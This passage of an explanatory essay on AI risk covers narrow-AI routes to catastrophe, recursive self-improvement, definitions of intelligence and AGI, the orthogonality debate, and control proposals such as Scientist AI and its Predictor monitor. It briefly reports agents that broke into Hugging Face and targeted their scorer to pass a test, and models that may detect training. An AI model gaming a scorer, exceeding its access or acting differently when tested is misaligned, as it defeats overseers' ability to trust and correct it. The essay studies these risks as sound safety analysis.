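A narrow tool could also contribute to a catastrophe that none of its users wanted. In 2017, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, held three workshops with AI and nuclear experts. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) draws on those workshops to explore what might happen by 2040.

Nuclear deterrence works only if a country that suffers a surprise attack can still retaliate. Russia and China therefore put many of their missiles on vehicles that move by road or rail and are hard to find. An AI that was good at combining and interpreting sensor data might find them. If a rival had such a system, the owner of the missiles might fear losing them in a first strike, and in a crisis might fire first. The AI would only have located the missiles, without making any decision about war.

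The system needn't work well to have this effect. Suppose that a country has 50 launchers and its rival can find and destroy each with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. About five would survive on average, and the chance that none survives is

$$0.9^{50} \approx 0.5\%,$$

so attacking would be madness. At 99.9% per launcher, the chance of destroying all 50 is about 95%. The country under threat can't inspect its rival's software, and it may not know which figure is closer to the truth. Geist and Lohn suggest that a capability that nearly works may be more dangerous than one that already does.

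Detecting a launcher isn't enough to destroy it, however, because it can drive away while a missile is in the air. RAND calculated that an attacker would need three very large warheads to be confident of destroying one launcher after a ten-minute flight. Weapons fired from close by would need only one or two, but a rival would notice them being moved near its borders. Geist and Lohn see this as an opportunity for arms control, since governments could agree to keep such weapons at a distance and could check that the agreement was being followed.

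The experts at the workshops disagreed about whether AI would ever be able to find the launchers. Some expected poor data and decoys to defeat it. Others thought that the country with the launchers could learn to fool the software, and would feel safe again once it was confident that its tricks worked. Better detection could even reduce the risk of war by making false alarms less likely, such as the one in 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported an American attack that wasn't happening. The experts agreed that the riskiest time would come just after a new capability arrived, before people understood its limits.

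Some participants also argued that judging whether to escalate a conflict is so broad a problem that any computer better than humans at it would be better than them at everything. If so, a trustworthy AI adviser on nuclear war would have to be general. But the argument doesn't apply to a task as narrow as finding vehicles in sensor data. In *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, Lohn and Geist (2018) described the AI of the time as specialised but still thought it could make nuclear war more likely.

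This argument is based on expert opinion and reasoning about incentives, and nobody can test it safely. It also depends on governments being hostile, armed and frightened enough to act on incomplete information, as they have been before.

### A narrow AI researcher and its successor

Suppose a program is excellent at making AI training cheaper but useless at everything else, so it couldn't persuade a guard or plan a coup. Its developer could still use its discoveries to train a broad model that pursues goals, and that model might have every property the takeover argument requires. The broad model would then cause the catastrophe, even if the research program had no goals of its own and followed its instructions perfectly.

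This route still requires a general agent, so doubts about such agents are also reasons to doubt this catastrophe. But people who expect general agents to take a long time because current systems seem too narrow may have overlooked how a narrow system could speed up their development.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish capabilities that help improve AI algorithms, which they call narrow (whether they really are is a separate question), from the broad capabilities that matter for the rest of the economy. In their model, only the narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, so AI could get rapidly better at improving algorithms while progressing slowly elsewhere. They consider this more likely in the near term than rapid improvement at everything, because software can check whether a training method is faster but can't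 easily check most other work.

They use "narrow" to describe what a skill is useful for, and research may involve many kinds of task. Adjusting an existing algorithm until a measurement improves is one clearly narrow part of research. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an agent that does this to a robot that helps pick apples, and note a common view that agents so far have picked only the low-hanging ones.

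A system that can do only part of the research soon runs out of ways to help. Suppose training a model has two steps that cost £50 million each. If AI makes one step ten times cheaper, the total falls from £100 million to £55 million. Making that step free would save only another £5 million. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst of progress a "growth spurt", and it ends unless AI also starts to improve the other step.

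To go further, somebody has to choose promising questions, recognise when a good result is a fluke, and invent methods that don't resemble the old ones. These look like broad skills. Companies use general language models for AI research, which is some evidence that narrow systems aren't good enough. A narrow program therefore seems unlikely to build a general agent by itself, but it would be working with the company's researchers, who could supply the judgement it lacked. It might also find by chance a method that makes models broader, such as Cunningham and colleagues' example of one that lets models learn from very little data and keep learning while people use them.

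### Whether the feedback is strong enough

A narrow researcher could bring general agents forward by a few months or by many years, depending partly on whether each improvement makes the next one easier to find. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in staff or computing power from outside. Their condition comes to

$$r \times e \times 6.5 > 1.$$

Here $r$ is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. The paper takes it to be about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year. The number 6.5 describes how far the Epoch Capabilities Index rises as algorithms become more efficient, and it implies that one more point takes an efficiency improvement of roughly 15%. The proportion by which one more point raises research productivity, $e$, is unknown. It has to exceed $1/6.5$, or about 15%, to match the improvement that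 the next point requires.

The paper's rough estimate is that each point raises productivity by 9%. Engineers at Anthropic said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive, at a time when the best models were about 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had no clear benefit when it came out in February 2025. That works out to 9% a point, since $4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$, though the authors think the engineers probably overestimated their gains. At 15% a point, the engineers would have been more than nine times as productive.

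This is reassuring about the period as a whole, but less so about its end. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the recent rate would be 19% a point, which is above the threshold. Nobody has measured how the gain was spread, though Cunningham and colleagues believe the rate has been rising. They cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Anthropic also compared research decisions by its models and by people. The models did better 50% of the time in 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026.

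Several things could limit the feedback even if the rate passes 15%. New algorithms may need more computing power to be useful, experiments also take computing power, and good training data may run short. Local opposition got at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026. In a July note for METR, two of the paper's authors listed research-specific skill as another reason an acceleration might stall. They didn't find the evidence for any of these obstacles overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

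The speed of AI research isn't a reliable sign of whether its improvements are amplifying one another. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a "reproduction number" for AI research, which is above 1 if improvements amplify one another from one generation of models to the next. Research can be very fast while the number is below 1, for example because it was productive to begin with, and the number can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration.

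Whether AI can do all of the research would therefore be a poor test of whether the risk had begun. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) argues that Anthropic's February risk report overlooked how much AI might speed up research before automating all of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that systems able to build their own successors might increase the risk of people losing control.

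### Severe harm and irreversible harm

The arguments require little breadth, but they differ in almost everything else:

| Head | Worm | Design tool | Detection system | AI researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | One method | One branch of science | Interpreting sensor data | Part of AI research |
| Capability | Low, if many machines share a flaw | Enough to find designs that really work | Enough to frighten a rival | Enough to speed up work on general agents |
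| Goals | None, or a fixed one from its author | The user's | None | An assigned task |
| Autonomy | Complete | None | None beyond its analysis | Some, within experiments |
| Affordances | Running on other people's machines | Showing designs | Showing locations | Running experiments, or only suggesting them |
| What people must do | Release it, and leave the flaw unrepaired | Want the harm, then make and use the weapon | Fear a first strike and act on it | Build and deploy the successor |

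Slammer spread around the whole world in minutes, but people could then repair the flaw and clear the networks. A version that erased hard drives might have led to deaths in hospitals and permanently destroyed records. The damage would have been severe, and perhaps catastrophic if enough services had failed together, but people could still have rebuilt. The imagined superhuman hacking agent could do more damage than Slammer because it could find new flaws, but people could still disconnect the machines it used.

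A chemical weapon doesn't copy itself, so the harm it does depends on how much of it someone can make and spread. This makes a global catastrophe unlikely even if a program invents an extremely toxic one. An infectious disease does copy itself, and the simplest model of an epidemic uses the same equation as the worm, with the number of susceptible people as the upper limit. Specialised biology tools could therefore contribute to much larger disasters than chemistry tools, if someone manages the rest of the work.

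Nuclear war is the clearest case of a global catastrophe that a narrow system could contribute to without a general agent or anyone who wanted the result. Whether it would be irreversible depends on the war's size and whether the survivors could rebuild. The detection system would only have made the war more likely, and governments could reduce that risk without changing the AI by agreeing where to station their weapons.

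The AI researcher could lead to a permanent loss of human control, but only by helping to create a successor with the breadth, goals and autonomy it lacks. Limits on the AI researcher itself would give little protection if its developer could still use its discoveries to train that successor.

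## Arguments that confuse breadth with agency

Several well-known definitions of intelligence and AGI combine breadth and agency in one concept. Anyone who starts from one of them can conclude that a system will pursue goals because it knows a great deal, without offering evidence that one leads to the other. Sceptics err in the opposite direction when they conclude that a system can't do much harm because it has no goals or isn't general.

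### Intelligence as success at goals

The best-known mathematical definition comes from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which drew on many earlier definitions from psychology. In words, intelligence is how well an agent can achieve goals across a wide range of environments. The formula is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu},$$

and its symbols have these meanings:

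- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the universal intelligence of the agent $\pi$. The agent is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
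- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment in the total, which halves with every extra bit.

Suppose only two environments existed, a simple one that takes 10 bits to describe and a game that takes 13. The simple one counts eight times as much. A specialist that earns 0.9 in the game and nothing elsewhere scores $0.9/2^{13}$, or about 0.00011. A generalist that earns 0.2 in each environment scores $0.2/2^{10} + 0.2/2^{13}$, or about 0.00022, twice as much. For the same reason, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue has very low universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that records which actions have earned reward and usually repeats the best one.

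The ranking depends on the weights. If the two environments counted equally, the specialist would win by an average of 0.45 to 0.2. The definition's weights are based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects this justification for the weights.

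The formula scores only agents acting in environments, whatever the weights. Legg and Hutter allow that something might be intelligent in an abstract sense without an objective, but they set this possibility aside because such intelligence would be "unobservable" and would make no practical difference. One can still score a question-answering model by treating each reply as an action and its grade as a reward, but the score then measures how well the model earns grades. A model that is able to answer correctly but doesn't use that ability scores as badly as one that lacks it, so the score doesn't capture the distinction between ability and goal-directedness that Everitt and colleagues tried to measure.

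This is a reasonable choice for a theory of agents. Legg and Hutter present the formula as a definition rather than a test, since nobody can compute $K$ in general. But the definition can't support the claim that intelligent systems tend to pursue goals, because it counts a system as intelligent only to the extent that it achieves goals.

### Two definitions of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This definition combines breadth, capability and autonomy, and the physicist Anthony Aguirre even reads the letters as "autonomous general intelligence".

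*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult's thinking, with no requirement for autonomy. It scores AI systems in ten areas taken from a leading theory of human cognitive abilities, including knowledge, reasoning, working memory, vision and speed. Each area counts for 10% of the total, and AGI requires a score of 100%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories.

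Planning is worth 1% of the total. The sample task is to plan a 14-day trip to three European cities that fits the available flights and lets the traveller meet a friend in Bucharest. A system can write a correct itinerary without booking anything or caring whether the trip happens. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition doesn't specify whether performance in response to prompts is enough. If it is, a system can meet either of the two definitions without meeting the other.

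A model could answer every question in the ten areas as well as an educated adult and remember what it learned last week, yet do nothing until someone asks. It would score 100% and count as AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, but it would fail OpenAI's because it isn't highly autonomous. An agent could also do most paid work better than people do, without supervision, but be unable to store new memories. It would rely on a very long input text and files of notes instead. This agent could meet OpenAI's definition, but it could score at most 90% under Hendrycks and colleagues'. They regard such workarounds as "capability contortions" that hide a weakness, and they doubt that long inputs would be enough for tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. If they are right, this agent would be hard to build, but that is a prediction about engineering and doesn't follow from either definition.

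They also mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft have considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. That definition requires neither breadth nor agency, and they object that a narrow product such as the iPhone can also make billions.

Readers can therefore infer little about risk from a headline that "AGI has arrived" until they know which definition the writer is using. Hendrycks and colleagues usefully list other kinds of AI that could matter strategically and could arrive before or after AGI. They define "Self-Sustaining AI" and "Pandemic AI", for example, by specific capabilities rather than by matching an educated adult at everything. The first can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence without help. The second can engineer and produce a new pathogen that could cause a pandemic.

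### A charge of equivocation

The word "intelligence" may cause the same trouble in the argument for existential risk. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) reconstruct what they call the standard argument, which has two premises. The singularity claim is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom formulated, is that a system's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be (a final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake). A highly intelligent system could therefore have making paper clips as its only final goal. Together, the premises are supposed to show that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

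Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think each is true only in a different sense of "intelligence". The singularity claim is about general intelligence, since Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

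They then try to repair the argument by using one sense of "intelligence" throughout. If it means general intelligence in both premises, the orthogonality thesis would need a new defence. People can ask whether their goals are worth having and sometimes change them, so a system that far exceeded people in virtually every domain should be able to do this too.

Suppose instead that "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence in both premises. Programs that are superhuman at chess and Go already have a lot of it, and they threaten nobody because they never consider anything outside the game. To become dangerous, a Go program would have to consider enough of the world to notice that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon imagine such a program, "AlphaGo+++". They ask why it could conclude this, or that killing everyone would improve its chances, but not that some things matter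 more than winning at Go. It seems arbitrary to them that the program's view would widen that far but stop just before ethics.

### Häggström's reply

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent system could reflect on its final goal, though he isn't sure how often it would. But he argues that it would nearly always keep that goal, because it would have no other standard for judging the alternatives. If a system whose goal is to maximise paper clips considered preserving ecosystems instead, it would judge both goals by which would lead to more paper clips.

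There are exceptions. For example, the system would adopt the new goal if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paper clip unless it did, and offered to maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paper clips in return. It would make the change because doing so would result in more paper clips.

Häggström also points out that "able to reach a thought" could mean able to consider it or able to accept it. AlphaGo+++ can certainly consider the claim that killing everyone is bad, but it may not accept it. Greater intelligence makes a system less likely to accept false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the claim is false and a clever Go player will reject it, but if "bad" means "causes suffering", the player can see that the claim is true and still have no reason to care.

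Häggström acknowledges a gap in this defence. Perhaps there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any agent that knows them will act on them. If all three claims are true, a paper-clip maximiser would eventually stop making paper clips. In arguing that it wouldn't stop, Häggström assumes that a stable goal of that kind is possible, which is part of what he is trying to show, and he admits to "a bit of circularity". He doubts that all three claims are true but gives them some probability. If that probability is 30%, and the risk of catastrophe is 10% if they are not all true, the overall risk is at least $0.7 \times 10\% = 7\%$. It could be higher, because objective morality might not favour human survival.

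Häggström's reply successfully answers the charge that the argument has to change the meaning of "intelligence" halfway through. Both premises can use the same meaning, skill at achieving goals across many environments. Such a skill could let a system act beyond the Go board without giving it any reason to abandon Go, because learning that people value something isn't the same as valuing it. Müller and Cannon are right that the line between the two kinds of thought needs an explanation, and Häggström explains it by saying that the system adopts the thoughts that serve its goal.

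The reply doesn't show that anyone will build such a system. The orthogonality thesis is about what could exist, and Häggström's mechanism applies only to an agent that judges everything by one fixed goal. People don't seem to be like that, and models trained on human text may not be either. An AI with several conflicting aims might revise some of them after reflection, with no guarantee that the changes would be good. The reply shows that the standard argument can be valid, but it gives almost no indication of how likely the conclusion is.

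Müller and Cannon's distinction between instrumental and general intelligence only partly matches the one between breadth and agency. Instrumental intelligence includes goal-directedness and planning, and it can be narrow, as in a chess program, or broad, as in the paper-clip maximiser. General intelligence, as they use the term, includes breadth and also the ability to step back from a goal and judge it, which is distinct from both breadth and agency. A chatbot with no lasting goals can write a thoughtful essay on whether counting grains of sand is a worthwhile life, whereas AlphaGo has a goal but can't examine it. So their argument doesn't show that a broad system must be an agent, or that a broad agent must be safe.

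### Intelligence without a drive to dominate

Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the distinction more clearly in their 2019 article "Don't Fear the Terminator". They argued that people overestimate the danger of an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. The two went together in our own history because clever primates could use their intelligence to rise in the group. But animals got their survival instinct from natural selection, which AI systems didn't go through. The intelligence of AI systems can therefore serve whatever goals we set.

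This is close to the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom uses to warn about AI. He agrees with LeCun and Zador that intelligence doesn't bring its own goals, though they use the point to reassure. They disagree about whether a system needs a drive to dominate before it will resist people. The argument from instrumental convergence is that it doesn't. In the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, which Müller and Cannon quote, a robot "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone will switch the robot off on its way to the café. Disabling the switch raises its chance of returning with the coffee from 90% to 100%, so the goal of fetching coffee is enough to give it a reason to do so, even without a survival instinct.

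The reply works only for a robot that knows what the switch does, can disable it, plans far enough ahead to see the benefit, and has no other objective that counts against doing so. A model that answers one question and stops doesn't meet these conditions, so LeCun and Zador's reassurance is fair for ChatGPT-3.5. It's much weaker for agents that work for days on an assigned task. Nobody gave the agents that broke into Hugging Face a drive to dominate. They attacked other people's systems because doing so seemed useful for passing a test. But for the reasons Thorstad and Tarsney give, that episode doesn't support a general prediction that AI will seek lasting power. LeCun and Zador are right that intelligence alone doesn't create a motive, but they assume too quickly that only a motive to dominate would be dangerous.

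### Two inferences to safety

*It only predicts text, so it is harmless.* The investor Marc Andreessen made a broader version of this argument in his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He argued that AI is mathematics and code rather than a living thing, so it has no goals and won't decide to kill us. He accepted in the same essay that criminals and hostile governments will use AI, so he didn't conclude that it was harmless in every respect.

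That concession shows that the argument assumes harm has to start with something the AI wants. It also assumes that a text predictor will remain one, although scaffolds and reinforcement learning can turn it into an agent. A system can consist of mathematics and code and still have goals, as AlphaGo does. Few companies sell anything close to a system for which the inference would hold. The developer would have to keep it a pure predictor, prevent anyone from connecting it to tools, remove or guard its dangerous knowledge, and deal with predictions that come true because people believe them.

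*It is not general, so it is harmless.* Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith's book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World: Artificial Intelligence without Fear* (2022) argues that AGI is mathematically impossible. Even if the mathematics were right, it would justify the subtitle only if every serious danger came from AGI. A computer worm, a disease-design tool and a system for finding nuclear missiles could all be seriously dangerous without being AGI. Müller and Cannon are more careful. They think game-playing programs pose no existential risk, but accept that highly capable instrumental AI could cause great damage, perhaps even a catastrophe.

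The inference is also unreliable for takeover risk, where breadth does matter, because a system that is "not general" may fall only slightly short of generality. On Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, a system that could do everything except judge music would score 99% and wouldn't be AGI, but it could still have the skills that takeover requires. A sceptic needs to show that AI will lack those skills.

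### Two inferences to danger

One such argument is that an AI will seek power because it passes every examination. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, made roughly this argument in its open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. OpenAI had just released GPT-4 and advertised its high marks in professional exams. The institute noted that AI was becoming competitive with humans at general tasks, then asked whether we should build "nonhuman minds" that might replace us and "risk loss of control of our civilization". These were questions rather than predictions, and many people signed for other reasons, but the letter did not explain why general competence would lead to loss of control.

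One of the two parts of this leap is the inference from exam results to general competence. Krakauer notes that researchers usually take scores on sets of benchmarks as evidence for or against general intelligence. In *AI going rogue?*, a review of 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) relay the criticism that this draws conclusions about overall ability from performance in particular domains. Similarly, Hendrycks and colleagues found that 2025 models did impressively on complex benchmarks but failed about half of the team's own tests, many of which were simple.

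The other part of the argument infers motive from competence, and better exams wouldn't support that inference. An exam tests whether a system can answer when asked. To argue that the system will seek power, one needs evidence about whether its training rewarded results and whether, without exact instructions, it keeps pursuing a goal when obstacles appear or breaks rules to succeed. High marks still matter because a capable system could do more harm if it had a motive to seek power, but they give little evidence of whether it has one.

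Bareis and colleagues find a related suggestion in the name of a benchmark, *Humanity's Last Exam*, which they think implies that humanity faces a drastic outcome if AI passes. That reads a lot into a title, though the name does show how easily a test score can sound like a threat. The name gives no argument that such an outcome would follow, and people can find the benchmark useful without accepting the implication.

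One such argument is that a system that beats every human at one game will therefore escape control. Steve Omohundro's 2014 paper "Autonomous technology and the greater human good" contains the best-known example, which Müller and Cannon retell. A computer has the goal of playing chess as well as possible. After improving itself many times, it works out that more computing power, a secure supply of electricity and its own survival would help. It might then study its opponents' psychology, or decide that the safest course is to take all the energy for itself or kill everyone.

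Omohundro's argument is missing the premise that the computer knows there is a world outside chess and has some way to affect it. He can imagine a computer like that, but being good at chess doesn't provide the knowledge. Legg and Hutter observe that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. A program that limited couldn't plan for a power cut either.

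Someone could supply the premise by giving the same goal to a broad model with tools. If told to win at chess, the model might look for a better move, but it might also look for the file that records the score, much as the agents in the Hugging Face breach targeted their scorer.

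## Proposals to build powerful AI without breadth or without agency

If a catastrophe requires several properties at once, a developer can prevent it by leaving one of them out. A broad model with no goals has no reason to seize power, and an agent that knows only its own field wouldn't know how to. Some researchers therefore want to keep agency out of the most capable part of an AI system. Others would divide broad capabilities among many limited components, or have governments regulate systems more strictly the more dangerous properties they combine.

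The logic is sound for a single system, but takeover could start with any developer's system. Suppose 20 companies could build a dangerous general agent, and each has a 95% chance of leaving out the crucial property. If their choices are independent, the chance that all of them leave it out is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\%.$$

A safe design therefore protects the world only if nearly everyone uses it, or if it also helps defend against systems others build. Each proposal also protects only against catastrophes that require the property it leaves out. A person could still use the knowledge of a model without agency to make a weapon, and a narrow agent could still spread as a computer worm.

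### Comprehensive AI Services

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed Comprehensive AI Services, a way to have general AI without a general agent. Each service does a bounded task, and the collection as a whole is general. To develop a drug, for example, a company might use one service to search the literature, another to propose molecules, another to predict side effects and another to design a trial. Each stops when it has delivered its result. If no service can do a new task, a service that specialises in AI development builds one that can. The collection could eventually do everything a superintelligent agent could do, including AI research.

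Drexler thinks bounded tasks make power-seeking less useful. A service whose objective is to produce a cheap bridge design by Friday gains little from power it could use only next year, and its objective can also penalise computing time. He allows services to have broad knowledge. A translation program, for example, needs to know a lot about the world but uses that knowledge only to translate. People could check an important proposal by having several different systems criticise it without sharing memories, which would make collusion hard.

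One difficulty is that bounded services may together form an unbounded agent, as could happen in Carlsmith's example of a company that combines several programs to raise its earnings. Drexler points out that competing services don't share one set of preferences, so we can't treat them all as a single agent. That answer is persuasive for rival providers, but much less so for one company that connects its own services and directs them all towards profit.

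Drexler returned to the report in 2023, after GPT-4 came out. He had expected specialised systems to provide the services, but found that one language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He still thought the report's abstract picture fitted well, because companies adapt a general model to particular roles. But he conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that a language model can play the part of an agent with any goal, depending on the prompt.

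This concession weakens the proposal. In the original version, a translation service couldn't run a military campaign because nobody had built it to. If the service is a general model instructed to translate, new instructions may be enough to change its role. The limits on what it does then depend on who controls its instructions and tools.

Drexler warned that services could help people with bad intentions and make dangerous agents easier to build, and he never claimed that they would be safe in general. The proposal also does nothing to prevent gradual disempowerment, since a collection of services that can do all human work is what the argument for that risk describes.

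### How Scientist AI would work

Scientist AI keeps breadth and capability in one system and leaves out agency. Bengio and colleagues proposed it in 2025 as a model that explains the world without trying to change it. One part proposes theories to explain the data, and the other uses them to answer questions with probabilities. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe the design in more detail. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a bridge will collapse this year:

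1. Before training, software labels the data. If a website claims that the bridge is sound, the data record only that the website made this claim on a certain date. A sensor reading can go in as a fact.
2. When the engineer asks her question, a model called the Explainer suggests statements that might matter, such as "the cables are corroded".
3. A model called the Predictor estimates how likely each statement is and what would follow from it. If it gives corrosion a probability of 30%, collapse 10% with corrosion and collapse 0.1% without, its answer is $0.3 \times 10\% + 0.7 \times 0.1\% \approx 3.1\%$.
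4. Ordinary software checks whether giving the answer would be too dangerous, then either shows it or withholds it. It can also show the statements behind the answer.

The labelling is meant to stop the model from adopting the aims of the people who wrote its training text. An ordinary language model learns to continue a threat as a threatening person would. The Predictor instead has to explain why someone made the threat, and that person's aim is one possible explanation. It can therefore predict how liars and schemers behave without having to talk like them.

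The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes long-running plans harder to carry out. Most importantly, its training never rewards an answer for what happens after somebody reads it, a property the designers call "consequence invariance". Developers may add later events to the data for a future model, but they can't use the effects of the current model's answers to choose which version to keep. This rule is stricter than the erasure method for oracles, which rewards an oracle for predicting real outcomes, but only when nobody sees the prediction.

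Scientist AI also addresses self-fulfilling predictions. The 2025 proposal was to ask what would happen if the AI didn't exist or had no influence. In the 2026 version, the Predictor can take its own influence into account, and when several answers would each come true if given, the surrounding software chooses between them. Asked whether a bank will fail when it fails only if people expect it to, the software could choose "no" because that answer does less harm. This choice still exercises power over the bank's customers, but it follows a written rule that people can inspect.

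### A check on other agents

The same Predictor can check an agent's actions. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a scaffold that proposes to install a software patch. The scaffold has the goal and makes the plan, while the Predictor estimates what the patch would do. If the estimated risk is too high, the software blocks the installation.

For the Predictor's own answers, Bengio and colleagues compare the probability of a specified harm if the software releases an answer, $p_1$, with its probability if the software withholds it, $p_0$. The increase in risk is

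$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0},$$

and the software withholds the answer if $\Delta$ reaches a threshold $\alpha$. If an answer would raise the risk from 0.1% to 0.2%, then $\Delta \approx 0.69$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the user would get no answer. The rule responds to the relative increase, so an answer that raises a risk from 1% to 2% gets nearly the same score.

A limit on each answer doesn't limit their combined effect, though. Suppose 100 answers each raise $\Delta$ by only 0.05, and the increases add up. Each answer would pass, but together they would multiply the odds of harm by $e^5$, or about 148, turning a risk of 0.01% into about 1.5%. Bengio and colleagues set a second threshold for the whole deployment and assume that a perfectly honest Predictor would stay below it. They acknowledge that this assumption doesn't follow from the rule for single answers.

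People also have to specify the harm, which the designers call a very difficult question. For an agent, the software needs a safe default too, because refusing to act can be dangerous, for example when the agent is driving a car.

### The case that training won't produce a hidden agent

A neural network could in principle develop goals that nobody rewarded. The 2026 paper's main theorem limits the chance that this happens to the Predictor:

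$$P(\text{dangerous Predictor}) \le C \times R.$$

If randomly initialised networks are grouped by how badly they do on the training objective, $R$ is the largest share of dangerous networks in any one group. $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

The argument for a small $R$ is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Suppose a harmful plan works only if the Predictor underestimates the danger on 40 separate questions, and each error is independently as likely to be an overestimate as an underestimate. The probability that all 40 are underestimates is $2^{-40}$, or about one in a trillion. But real errors often share a cause. If the Predictor wrongly believes that a certain chemical is harmless, it may underestimate the danger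 on all 40 questions. The paper excludes honest, uncoordinated mistakes from its guarantee, but errors caused by a single false belief can look much like coordinated ones from outside.

The argument for a small $C$ is that training contains no signal that favours dangerous networks. This is plausible, and it is an advantage over training that rewards an agent for results, but it is not a measurement of $C$. Researchers also can't estimate $R$ among accurate networks just by sampling randomly initialised ones, because these almost never predict anything well. The theorem follows in a few lines of algebra from the assumption that $C$ is limited, so nearly all the reassurance comes from the informal arguments that $C$ and $R$ are small.

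A toy example in the paper shows what consequence invariance could achieve. A marker moves one step left or right along a line, and the Predictor's forecasts are self-fulfilling, so a forecast of a 60% chance of moving right makes that chance 60%. An agent could use such forecasts to steer the marker to position 5 by pushing it right from below and left from above. Under the paper's stricter version of consequence invariance, the Predictor must treat mirror-image positions alike. If it pushes right at position 3, it must push left at position −3, away from 5, so it can't steer towards 5 from everywhere. It could still steer towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection depends on the world having suitable symmetries, and the paper doesn't analyse how many there are.

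Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse and the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor, so their argument doesn't address either, even if it works. An honest prediction of which attack would succeed is useful to an attacker. Predictors that never lie could also lead to gradual disempowerment if their advice is so good that people stop making decisions for themselves.

### What LawZero has produced

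Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. By late 2026, it had published a good deal of theory but no working version of the whole system. The safety paper specifies what the labelling step must do but gives no finished algorithm for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the safety paper as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and says the team has proposed experiments to test them.

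LawZero's *Research* page also presents an experiment on language models with between 8 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. All the models could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Some could also learn to distinguish two types of disturbance, one of which developers have used in training. A model might therefore be able to detect when it is being trained, which would make its behaviour in tests harder to trust. The experiment provides useful evidence about current models but doesn't test whether Scientist AI would work.

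LawZero at least has money and computing resources to try. It started with $40 million from philanthropists. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the core components. In September, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million, which LawZero (2026) says will go towards building "a fundamentally new form" of AI. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an admiring book excerpt published in November, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Scientist AI will first be used to check the actions of other companies' models. Starting there makes sense because those agents are already in use, and a good check could reduce the danger from them without anyone having to persuade their developers to stop.

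### Aguirre's three properties

In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre reads AGI as "autonomous general intelligence" and describes it as combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence (close to what we have called capability). He wants governments to treat this combination as the hazard. He argues that society can get most of what it wants from AI tools that lack at least one of the three, and that companies should not build systems with all three until somebody knows how to keep such systems under control.

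Aguirre proposes rules that get stricter with the number of properties a system has to a high degree:

| Tier | Systems covered | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | No requirement | No requirement |
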